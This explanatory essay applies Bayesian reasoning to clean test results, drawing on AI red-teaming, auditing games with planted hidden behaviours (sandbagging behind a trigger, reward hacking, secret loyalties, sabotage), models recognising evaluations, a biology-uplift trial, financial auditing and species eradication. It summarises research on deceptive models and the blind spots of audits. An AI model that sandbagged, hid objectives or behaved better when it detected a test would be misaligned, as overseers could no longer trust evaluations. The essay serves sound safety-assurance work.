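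Kaur's paper is a single-author preprint, and Kaur acknowledges that the mathematics is elementary and the harm rates are assumed. The result also depends on which two models the tester compares. If the tester compares a model with a 0.1% harm rate to one that never gives a harmful answer, the likelihood ratio is 0.59 instead of 0.77.

Kaur compares an unsafe model that gives harmful answers to 1% of prompts with an acceptable model that does so for 0.5%. In a test of 520 prompts, finding no harmful answers carries 1.4 times as much evidence as finding exactly one, measured on a logarithmic scale. Both results favour the acceptable model, because the unsafe model would give about five harmful answers on average and the acceptable one between two and three. If the acceptable rate is kept at half the unsafe rate, a single harmful answer counts against the model only when the unsafe rate is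 below about 0.27%.

### When many prompts count as few

Kaur's formula assumes that each prompt is a separate trial, but a skilled red-teamer reads each answer before writing the next prompt. If the first idea is a bad one, the next fifty prompts may fail for the same reason. Kaur therefore counts the whole campaign as one trial, even if it contains a hundred prompts. A second trial requires someone else to start again without seeing the first person's notes, and even then the two may share a blind spot, as AI reviewers often do. Likewise, the 3,000 hours that people spent attacking Anthropic's classifiers can't be converted into a number of independent trials.

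A single red-team campaign that finds nothing can still be strong evidence that a model is acceptable. Suppose, using the search power and false-alarm rate from earlier, that a red team would get harmful answers from 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. A campaign that finds nothing then has a likelihood ratio of 0.1/0.9, or 0.11. A fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 harmless answers to match that at a harm rate of 0.1%. But if the team is so good that it also succeeds against 85% of acceptable models, the likelihood ratio is 0.1/0.15, or 0.67, which is much weaker evidence. Kaur made up these percentages as illustrations. To measure the real ones, a laboratory would have to test its red team on a model known to be unsafe. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their testers succeed against them.

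Attempts to find flaws in AI systems can have a very low success rate. *Who Does What in AI Auditing* (2026) had 71 people try to make AI systems misbehave, with and without an AI assistant. On average, 4.0% of their attempts succeeded without the assistant and 14.2% with it. Thirty-five of the people never succeeded, with or without it. A company that hired one of the 71 at random and provided the assistant would have had at least a 49% chance of a test that found nothing wrong.

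Fixed prompts aren't fully independent either, because people who write tests often produce many variations on a few templates. A standard correction from survey research is:

effective number of prompts = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the average number of prompts in a family of variations, and ρ is the correlation between the answers within a family. If AdvBench's 520 prompts came in families of 25 with a correlation of 0.1, they would provide as much evidence as about 153 independent prompts. The likelihood ratio of a clean result for a harm rate of 1% versus 0.5% would then rise from 0.07 to 0.46. The correction is only approximate. Kaur prefers a model in which each family has its own harm rate, which gives about 0.28 with the same figures.

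Huang (2026), in *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance*, examines 456 recorded runs in which an AI agent handled a simulated customer's problems with a mobile phone service, with four attempts at each of 114 tasks. The agent never broke the rule limiting it to one tool call per message. If the runs were independent, the 95% upper bound on the rate of violations would be 0.66%. But an agent that follows the rule in one attempt at a task will probably follow it in the other three, so Huang counts tasks instead of runs, which raises the bound to 2.6%.

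### What the tests leave out

The same recordings show how much a test can miss when it checks the wrong thing. The benchmark's own check, which looks mainly at the outcome, passed 225 of the 456 runs. In 160 of those, the agent had broken at least one of 19 rules that Huang took from the service's policies and troubleshooting instructions. Checking for broken rules can miss errors too. One rule requires the agent to check how much data a customer has used before selling more, and the agent did so in all 181 runs where the rule applied. In one of these, it checked twice, told the customer that there was plenty left, and then sold the extra data anyway.

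Test prompts may also differ from the prompts a model receives after release. Kaur compared AdvBench and another public test, HarmBench, with 9,089 questions real people had asked chatbots. On a common measure of similarity, the test prompts scored about 0.18 against each other and about 0.06 against the real questions. Without reason to think the model responds to both kinds of prompt alike, a reviewer cannot use a clean test to put a limit on the harm rate in real use.

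This comparison is less damaging than it looks, because safety tests are meant to imitate attackers and most chatbot users aren't attackers. Comparing test prompts with real attacks would be more useful, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of such attacks. Attackers also vary their wording. Researchers have got around refusals by putting a request in the past tense, translating it, encoding it or presenting it as role-play. A model that refuses all 520 prompts may have learned to refuse that style of request and little else.

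### Hiding a flaw in a model

Researchers can plant a flaw in a model, as they do in software, and see whether auditors find it. In an auditing game, one team trains a model to behave in some undesirable way, and another team investigates without knowing what the behaviour is. In a 2025 game run by Samuel Marks and colleagues, the model's hidden objective was reward hacking, which means exploiting weaknesses in the way its answers are scored. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective.

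The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran a harder game on sandbagging. A model sandbags if it hides its real abilities during a test, which could lead evaluators to pass a dangerous model as harmless. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes how a red team prepared five models. Two performed below their ability, imitating a smaller model's answers, unless their input contained a hidden trigger. The other three were honest, but the red team gave two of them odd habits, such as switching languages mid-reasoning, to provoke false alarms.

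The auditors had 160 person-hours to read the five models' answers, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity. They classified only one model correctly. They suspected all three honest models and called a sandbagging model "the only model that should be deployed".

The auditors confidently cleared one of the two sandbagging models and cleared none of the three honest ones. With the uniform prior used earlier for planted flaws, the chance that they clear a model is 2/4 if it is sandbagging and 1/5 if it is honest. The likelihood ratio is 2.5, so a clean result from this audit would make sandbagging more likely. However, five models are far too few to estimate these chances well, and the red team had designed the honest ones to look suspicious.

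The testers then got another 80 hours and permission to train the models. They classified two of the five correctly, including the sandbagging model they had earlier cleared. The most useful technique was training a model on a single correct answer to a test question, which restored the full performance of both sandbagging models. But it sometimes improved the honest models as well, so it was better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. A developer who trains a model this way before testing it can be more confident in a clean result, even without knowing whether the model was sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues warn that their models may be easier to restore than one that sandbags on its own.

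Auditors do much better when a model doesn't hide what it is doing. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested Anthropic's methods for auditing its models before release. A person working with an AI auditing agent identified all three models trained to sabotage the company and suspected neither of two benign ones. The same calculation gives a likelihood ratio of 0.27 for a clean result. Treutlein and colleagues had not trained the saboteurs to conceal their behaviour, and they limit their conclusion to open sabotage.

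Human auditing games are slow, and nobody can repeat one with auditors who already know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent as the auditor. They made 56 versions of one language model, gave each one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as always flattering the user or subtly favouring Russia in policy discussions, and trained the models not to admit to them. The agent investigated each version 16 times with each set of tools. After each investigation it listed ten guesses at the hidden behaviour, and the investigation counted as a success if any of them was right. The table shows some of the results.

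| Tools available to the auditing agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation with the model | 35.5% |
| Conversation, plus a helper that gives the model raw text to continue | 58.0% |
| Conversation, plus a helper that makes the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Conversation, plus a helper that writes the opening words of the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Conversation, plus transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
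| Conversation, plus a way of pushing the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

The helper is another AI model that generates many varied inputs. Without it, the agent did no better with the same three techniques than with conversation alone, partly because it often didn't use them. Some tools distracted the agent and made it perform worse. For example, after reading Petri's transcripts, it spent much of its effort on the problems they suggested and asked the model fewer of its own questions.

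How the researchers had trained a model affected the agent's success rate as much as the tools did. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded 51% of the time with the easiest group of models, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. It succeeded 22% of the time with the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations and then received stronger training in concealment. With that group, no tool beat plain conversation by more than about two percentage points. The success rate also varied by behaviour. Using conversation alone, the agent found excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 investigations, but a habit of agreeing with mistaken users in only 17.

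These success rates could overestimate the power of a real audit, because the agent always had to list ten guesses and so never had to decide whether the model had a hidden behaviour at all. They could also underestimate it, because the agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model, and each investigation was short. An agent described in Anthropic's *building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* found seven of ten planted behaviours.

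An audit can also have no power to detect a flaw. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) tested models with a hidden loyalty to a beneficiary that showed only under certain conditions. Five fixed questioning techniques never detected the loyalty, even when the auditors knew the conditions. The detection rate rose modestly when the auditors knew the beneficiary but not the conditions. A real auditor would usually know neither, so a clean result would have a likelihood ratio of about 1.

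All these figures come from planted flaws, and nobody knows how well they apply to flaws that arise by accident. Sheshadri and colleagues say that planted behaviours may be easier to find than accidental ones, because the brief, specialised training that creates them leaves traces in a small part of the model. *Would this change your answer* (2026) adds that results from planted behaviours can vary a lot with the details of the training.

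### Models that recognise a test

An AI model may notice that it is being tested. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. They collected 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real conversations and coding sessions, and asked each model up to five questions about each transcript to see whether it could tell which kind it was. They scored the answers by AUROC, which is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more like a test than a randomly chosen real one, with ties counting as half. Guessing would score 0.5. The 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google beat that company's older ones.

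These scores measure what a model can do when asked, not whether it would suspect a test without being prompted or behave differently if it did. The transcripts can also distort the scores. Every model rated conversations with Anthropic's Claude as more like real use than conversations with other AI models, so Li and colleagues had to correct for the source of the real transcripts.

There is some evidence that models notice tests without prompting. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and sometimes this reasoning mentions that the situation looks like a test. Li and colleagues report that the rate of such remarks rose from 20% to 80% during Claude Sonnet 4.5's training. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on one leading model because the model made these remarks so often.

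A model that doesn't mention a test may still have recognised it. Li and colleagues note that models which don't write out their reasoning mention tests less than 1% of the time, but don't obviously behave as if they were unaware of them. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* reports that researchers could tell from the internal activity of each of six models whether a prompt came from a test or from real use. A reviewer who reads transcripts for signs of test recognition can therefore miss it, and finding no signs should be interpreted like any other unsuccessful search.

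Suppose 30% of comparable models are unsafe, meaning that they would give harmful answers to 1% of prompts. If a model answers 520 independent prompts harmlessly, the probability that it is unsafe falls to about 0.2%. Now suppose there is a 20% chance that an unsafe model would recognise the test and behave well throughout. The chance that an unsafe model passes is then 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.005, or about 20%, and the probability that a model that passes is unsafe is 8%. A million more harmless answers to prompts of the same kind would lower that probability only to 7.9%. Similarly, more listening in the Air France search could not have detected the silent beacons.

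An unsafe model can pass a test without recognising tests perfectly. Suppose it gives harmful answers to 1% of the prompts it takes for real use and to none of the others. It distinguishes tests from real use with an AUROC of 0.89, and it mistakes half of all real prompts for tests. If its ratings of how test-like prompts seem follow bell curves of equal width for test and real prompts, it will mistake only about 4% of test prompts for real use. Its harm rate is then 0.5% in real use but 0.04% in tests, and it has an 81% chance of answering all 520 test prompts harmlessly. A model with the same harm rate in real use that couldn't recognise tests would have a 7% chance.

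Few people claim that current models are this calculating. But Li and colleagues report that researchers have changed models' safety-related behaviour by suppressing or strengthening the internal signals associated with test recognition, so recognition can affect results. It can make a model look worse, if the model misbehaves because it has worked out that its actions in a simulation have no consequences. The main concern, though, is that it makes a model look better than it is. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the second *International AI Safety Report* that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release.

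### A trial of AI help for laboratory novices

Some tests of AI models measure what people can do with them. One worry is that a language model could help an untrained person make a dangerous virus. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone on five tasks that stood in for steps in producing a virus. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use the leading language models of the time, without the usual safety classifiers.

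Four of the 77 people with AI help completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of these success rates is 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI help cutting a novice's chance of success by about three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

The interval is wide because only nine people succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial expecting success rates of about 19% without AI help and 40% with it. From the actual rate in the group without AI help, they calculated that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Four of the nine people who succeeded had AI help. That split is 0.42 times as likely if the help doubles the odds of success as it is if the help makes no difference, and 0.16 times as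 likely if it triples them. The trial is therefore decent evidence against a large effect and weak evidence against a moderate one. Someone who thought a doubling and no effect equally likely before the trial should still give the doubling a probability of 30%.

Other results from the trial suggest a modest benefit. Hong and colleagues broke four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the group with AI help got that far. They also combined the data from all five tasks in a statistical model that they chose after seeing the results. It estimated that AI help multiplies the chance of success at a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

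The trial also provides little evidence about stronger models or more skilful users. The participants' models often gave them wrong genetic sequences, and Hong and colleagues point out that newer specialised tools make far fewer such errors. The participants had only four hours of training in using the models, and 40% of those with AI help never uploaded a picture to a model. For these reasons, Hong and colleagues say their result may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case.

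## When a clean result is enough to act on

After a clean result, somebody still has to decide whether to release the program or sign off the accounts. Two people who both estimate an 8% chance of a flaw can reasonably decide differently if one is releasing a video game and the other a pacemaker, because a flaw in the pacemaker can do much more harm.

### The acceptance threshold

Suppose the owner of an item can accept it or hold it back. Holding back a sound item costs D, the cost of a needless delay. Accepting a flawed one costs A, the extra loss compared with holding it back. If p is the probability of a flaw, accepting the item costs p × A on average and holding it back costs (1 − p) × D. Accepting is cheaper when:

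p × A < (1 − p) × D

p / (1 − p) < D / A

The owner should accept the item when the odds that it has a flaw are lower than the harm from a needless delay divided by the harm from accepting a flawed item.

Doctors use the same rule to decide when to treat a patient who may not be ill. *The threshold model revisited* traces it to Pauker and Kassirer, who compared the expected benefits of treating and not treating. We can also work backwards from a person's threshold to how they weigh the two possible mistakes. In an example from *Extensions to decision curve analysis*, a man would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer was at least 20%. The odds at 20% are one to four, so he must consider a missed cancer four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. Likewise, a company that releases code with an 8% chance of a flaw is acting as if a flaw would be at most about 12 times as bad as a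 delay.

If a flaw costs 100 times as much as a delay, the odds must fall below 0.01. Starting from even odds, the likelihood ratio of all the clean results together must therefore reach 0.01. Suppose each search misses 20% of flaws, independently of the others. Two clean searches give 0.04, three give 0.008 and four give 0.0016. Four are enough, but three is the minimum. The number depends on the base rate:

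| Base rate | Likelihood ratio needed | Clean searches needed |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.0025 | 4 |
| 50% | 0.01 | 3 |
| 30% | 0.023 | 3 |
| 5% | 0.19 | 2 |
| 0.5% | none | 0 |

Some searches can never bring the odds of a flaw below the threshold. If a shared blind spot hides 2% of flaws from every reviewer, the likelihood ratio can't fall below 0.02. The testing budget may also run out before the odds fall far enough, as Kaur showed for rare harms from AI models. The owner can then try a different method or reduce the harm an accepted flaw would do, for example by releasing the program to a few users first. If that cuts the harm from 100 times that of a delay to 20 times, the odds need only fall below 0.05, and two clean searches are enough if the odds started even.

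### When to search again

Now suppose the owner will accept the item unless somebody finds a flaw. Another search costs c. It helps only if there is a flaw, which has probability p, and the search finds it, which has probability s. The owner then avoids a loss of L, the cost of an accepted flaw minus the cost of fixing it. Another search is worth its cost when:

p × s × L > c

Here p is the probability of a flaw after all the clean searches so far, so the expected saving shrinks with each one. The table assumes even starting odds, a power of 80% and a loss of $1 million.

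| Clean searches so far | Probability of a flaw | Expected saving from another search |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | $400,000 |
| 1 | 17% | $133,000 |
| 2 | 3.8% | $31,000 |
| 3 | 0.8% | $6,300 |
| 4 | 0.2% | $1,300 |

If each search costs $2,000, the owner should pay for a fourth search but not a fifth. If each costs $10,000, the owner should stop after three. The break-even probability, c/(sL), is also the violation rate in the simplest inspection game.

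The power in this formula is the chance of detecting the flaws that remain. Late in a search, a different method may therefore be worth the effort even when repeating the same one isn't.

Wildlife managers face this decision when they have tried to wipe out an invasive species and no longer see any. The flaw here is a surviving animal. According to Ramsey, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Invasive species eradication*, many managers rely on rules of thumb, such as two years without a sighting for animals and three to five for weeds. Others wait until the probability that the species is gone passes 95% or 99%. A fixed threshold is easy to explain, but the choice is arbitrary and greatly affects how thorough the survey must be. Managers who are already 90% sure the species is gone can reach 95% if they find nothing in a survey that had a 53% chance of detecting survivors. To reach 99%, they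 need a survey with a 91% chance.

A third approach, which Ramsey and colleagues credit to Regan and others, is to stop surveying when the cost of the surveys plus the expected cost of stopping too early is lowest. Sakamoto, Kumagai and Goka (2017), in *Declaration of local chemical eradication of the Argentine ant*, applied it to two sites in Tokyo where traps had stopped catching ants after a poisoning campaign. A month's survey cost 40,000 yen, and they assumed that stopping too early would cost 59.8 times as much at one site and 87.9 times at the other. The total was lowest when surveys ended 12 and 10 months after the last sighting, respectively, when the probability that ants remained had fallen to 5%.

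The formula above gives the same answer for the first site. The probability there fell from 5% to 1% in five months, so each month's surveys had a power of about 28%. At a probability of 5%, another month would have saved, on average, 0.05 × 0.28 × 59.8, or about 0.8, times its cost.

Waiting for 99% certainty would have raised the expected cost by 24% at the first site and 21% at the second. Sakamoto and colleagues still recommended it, because surveys were cheap and the cost of an escape was hard to estimate. The best time to stop depends only weakly on that cost. At the first site, raising the assumed cost of an escape from that of 25 months of surveys to that of 200 months moved the best stopping time only from month 30 to month 35.

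### The audit risk model

Financial auditors check whether a company's accounts have a material misstatement, meaning an error or fraud large enough to matter to the people who rely on them. Many auditors plan their work with the audit risk model:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Inherent risk is the probability that a misstatement arises. Control risk is the probability that the company's controls fail to prevent or correct it. Detection risk is the auditor's miss rate. If these are 80%, 50% and 12.5%, the audit risk is their product, 5%. Auditors usually choose an acceptable audit risk first, then divide it by the inherent and control risks to find the highest miss rate they can allow.

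The 5% is measured across all audited companies, so the probability that accounts are wrong after a clean audit is higher. Suppose misstatements arise in 800 of 1,000 such companies, and controls correct 400 of them. Auditors find 350 of the other 400 and miss 50, which is 5% of the 1,000. But only 650 companies pass the audit, so the probability of a misstatement in one that passed is 50/650, or about 7.7%. To lower it to 5%, auditors would have to cut their miss rate from 12.5% to 7.9%.

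Leslie (1984), in *An Analysis of the Audit Framework Focusing on Inherent Risk*, criticized the version of the audit risk model that American standard-setters had recently adopted. In one of his examples, a misstatement arises with probability 75%. The model puts the audit risk at 2.25%, but the probability of a misstatement after a clean audit is 8.3%. If a misstatement is certain to arise, the model gives 3%, but the probability after a clean audit is 100%, because a clean audit then means that everyone missed the misstatement.

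Leslie's own formula gives 20% for the 1,000 companies, not 7.7%. He assumed that auditors would look into whatever a company's controls had caught, so he left out the 400 companies whose controls corrected a misstatement. That leaves 250 companies that passed, of which 50 have a misstatement. Kinney's *Discussant's Response to An Analysis of the Audit Framework* (1984) describes a more complete version, which counts the corrected accounts as sound and gives 7.7%. An auditor who doesn't know what the controls caught should use 7.7%, but one who learns that they caught nothing should use 20%, because controls that catch nothing are more likely to be weak.

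Kinney also allowed for false alarms. If one kind of audit test wrongly raises suspicion about 5% of sound accounts and another about 10%, fewer sound companies pass, and the share of passing companies with unsound accounts rises from 7.7% to 8.9%.

Johnstone (1994), in *Audit risk in terms of probabilities*, pointed out that audit risk and the probability of a misstatement after a clean audit needn't rise and fall together. Suppose 10% of accounts still have a misstatement when the auditor arrives, and the auditor misses 60% of those. The audit risk is 6%, higher than the 5% in the earlier example, but the probability of a misstatement after a clean audit is 6.3%, lower than in that example.

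Standard-setters reply that the model is only a planning aid. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which regulates the auditors of American listed companies, includes it in an appendix to *AS 2315* with the warning that it is "not intended to be a mathematical formula including all factors". The International Federation of Accountants' *International Standard on Auditing 200* treats risk assessment as a matter of judgement, not precise measurement. It also excludes false alarms from audit risk, on the ground that they are ordinarily insignificant.

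Kinney, who had taken part in the American board's debates, thought a simple formula couldn't be technically correct and a complex one wouldn't win the board's support. He also expected auditors who thought a misstatement likely to estimate its size and have the company correct it, instead of relying on the model. This makes the error less harmful where it is largest, and when misstatements are rare, the two figures are almost the same. Leslie replied that an auditor who uses the model only to plan never works out the risk that remains after a clean audit, and just assumes the target has been met. Leslie seems right, and the correction takes one line of arithmetic.

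### Measuring evidence with the Bayes factor

Auditors often check a sample of records. In a PCAOB example, an auditor can tolerate mistakes in 5% of records and finds none in a sample of 60. The auditor may then conclude that the risk of a rate above 5% is acceptably low. The rule of three gives the same limit, since 3/60 is 5%.

Derks, de Swart and colleagues (2025), in *The Bayesian Approach to Audit Evidence*, argue that auditors should measure such evidence with a Bayes factor. This is the probability of the data if the accounts are acceptable, divided by its probability if they aren't, so for a clean result it is one over the likelihood ratio used here. In their example, an auditor who can tolerate wrong signatures on up to 3% of purchase orders checks 99 and finds none. The usual significance test of "at most 3% are wrong" gives a p-value of 1, which means only that there is no evidence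 against the claim. (If the auditor tests "3% are wrong" instead, the p-value is 0.049, so the weakness is partly in the choice of hypothesis.)

In their Bayesian calculation, Derks and colleagues treat the auditor's favourable view of the company as 33 imaginary orders without a mistake. Adding these to a uniform prior gives a 64.5% probability that the error rate is acceptable. The 99 real orders raise that probability to 98.3%, with a Bayes factor of about 31.

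Derks and colleagues reproduce a scale on which a Bayes factor between 30 and 100 is "very strong" evidence. Such labels can't replace the acceptance threshold, because they don't reflect costs. If accepting bad accounts costs 100 times as much as a needless delay, a 1.7% chance that the rate is too high is still unacceptable, and the auditor needs 118 clean orders instead of 99.

The Bayes factor also depends on the prior. Without the 33 imaginary orders, the same sample gives a Bayes factor of about 650, even though the probability that the rate is acceptable is lower, at 95%. The uniform prior puts most of its weight on very high mistake rates, which a clean sample easily rules out.

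With this method, an auditor can keep checking until the evidence is sufficient. Suppose an auditor planned to check 99 orders and finds one mistake. Most audit guides recommend checking at least 99 more, for a total of 198, but Derks and colleagues calculate that a total of 156 would be enough.

A clean audit sample is strong evidence against errors much larger than the smallest that counts as material, which is why the probability in the purchase-order example rises so much. It does little to separate errors just above that size from errors just below it, because accounts with either are almost equally likely to pass. Woodhead's more radical criticism, that audit tests leave the risk unchanged unless their power jumps at exactly that size, therefore goes too far.

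### Reporting a clean result

Readers of a report may have different base rates and different costs, so a reviewer who gives only a verdict, or only a final probability, leaves them unable to work out their own. A report of a clean result should state:

- The scope: which version the reviewers examined, which parts and kinds of flaw they looked for, and what they left out.
- The effort: how many hours or tests they spent on each part, with which methods, and why they stopped.
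- The measured power: how many planted flaws they found out of how many, who planted them, and how often they raised false alarms. If nobody measured the power, the report should admit it.
- The independence of the reviewers: whether they saw each other's notes or shared tools, training or an employer, and how many planted flaws all of them missed.
- The assumptions about concealment: whether the figures assume that nobody hid a flaw, and whether the people who made the item knew what the reviewers would check.

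IFAC warns that audit tests that catch honest mistakes may miss fraud, for example when several people collude to forge documents, and that auditors aren't expected to be experts in spotting forgeries. The IAASB, which writes the international auditing standards, lists more transparency about auditors' work on fraud among the aims of its revised fraud standard, which has an effective date of 15 December 2026 (*ISA 240 Revised Fraud Fact Sheet*, 2025).

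Suppose two reviewers report that they worked separately, read a program's login and payment code but not its reporting code, and found no real flaws. They assumed that nobody had deliberately hidden any real flaws. Both reviewers missed the same two of 20 planted flaws. With the uniform prior, the estimated probability that both would miss a given flaw is 3/22, or about 14%.

Two customers start from a base rate of 30% and think a flaw would be ten times as bad as a delay, so they should accept the program if the probability of a flaw is below 9%. The first believes flaws in the reporting code are very unlikely, and puts the probability of a flaw anywhere in the program at 5.5%. The second thinks a quarter of flaws would be in that code, which raises the overall miss rate to 35% and the probability of a flaw in the program to 13%. The first customer should accept the program, and the second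 should wait until somebody has read the reporting code.
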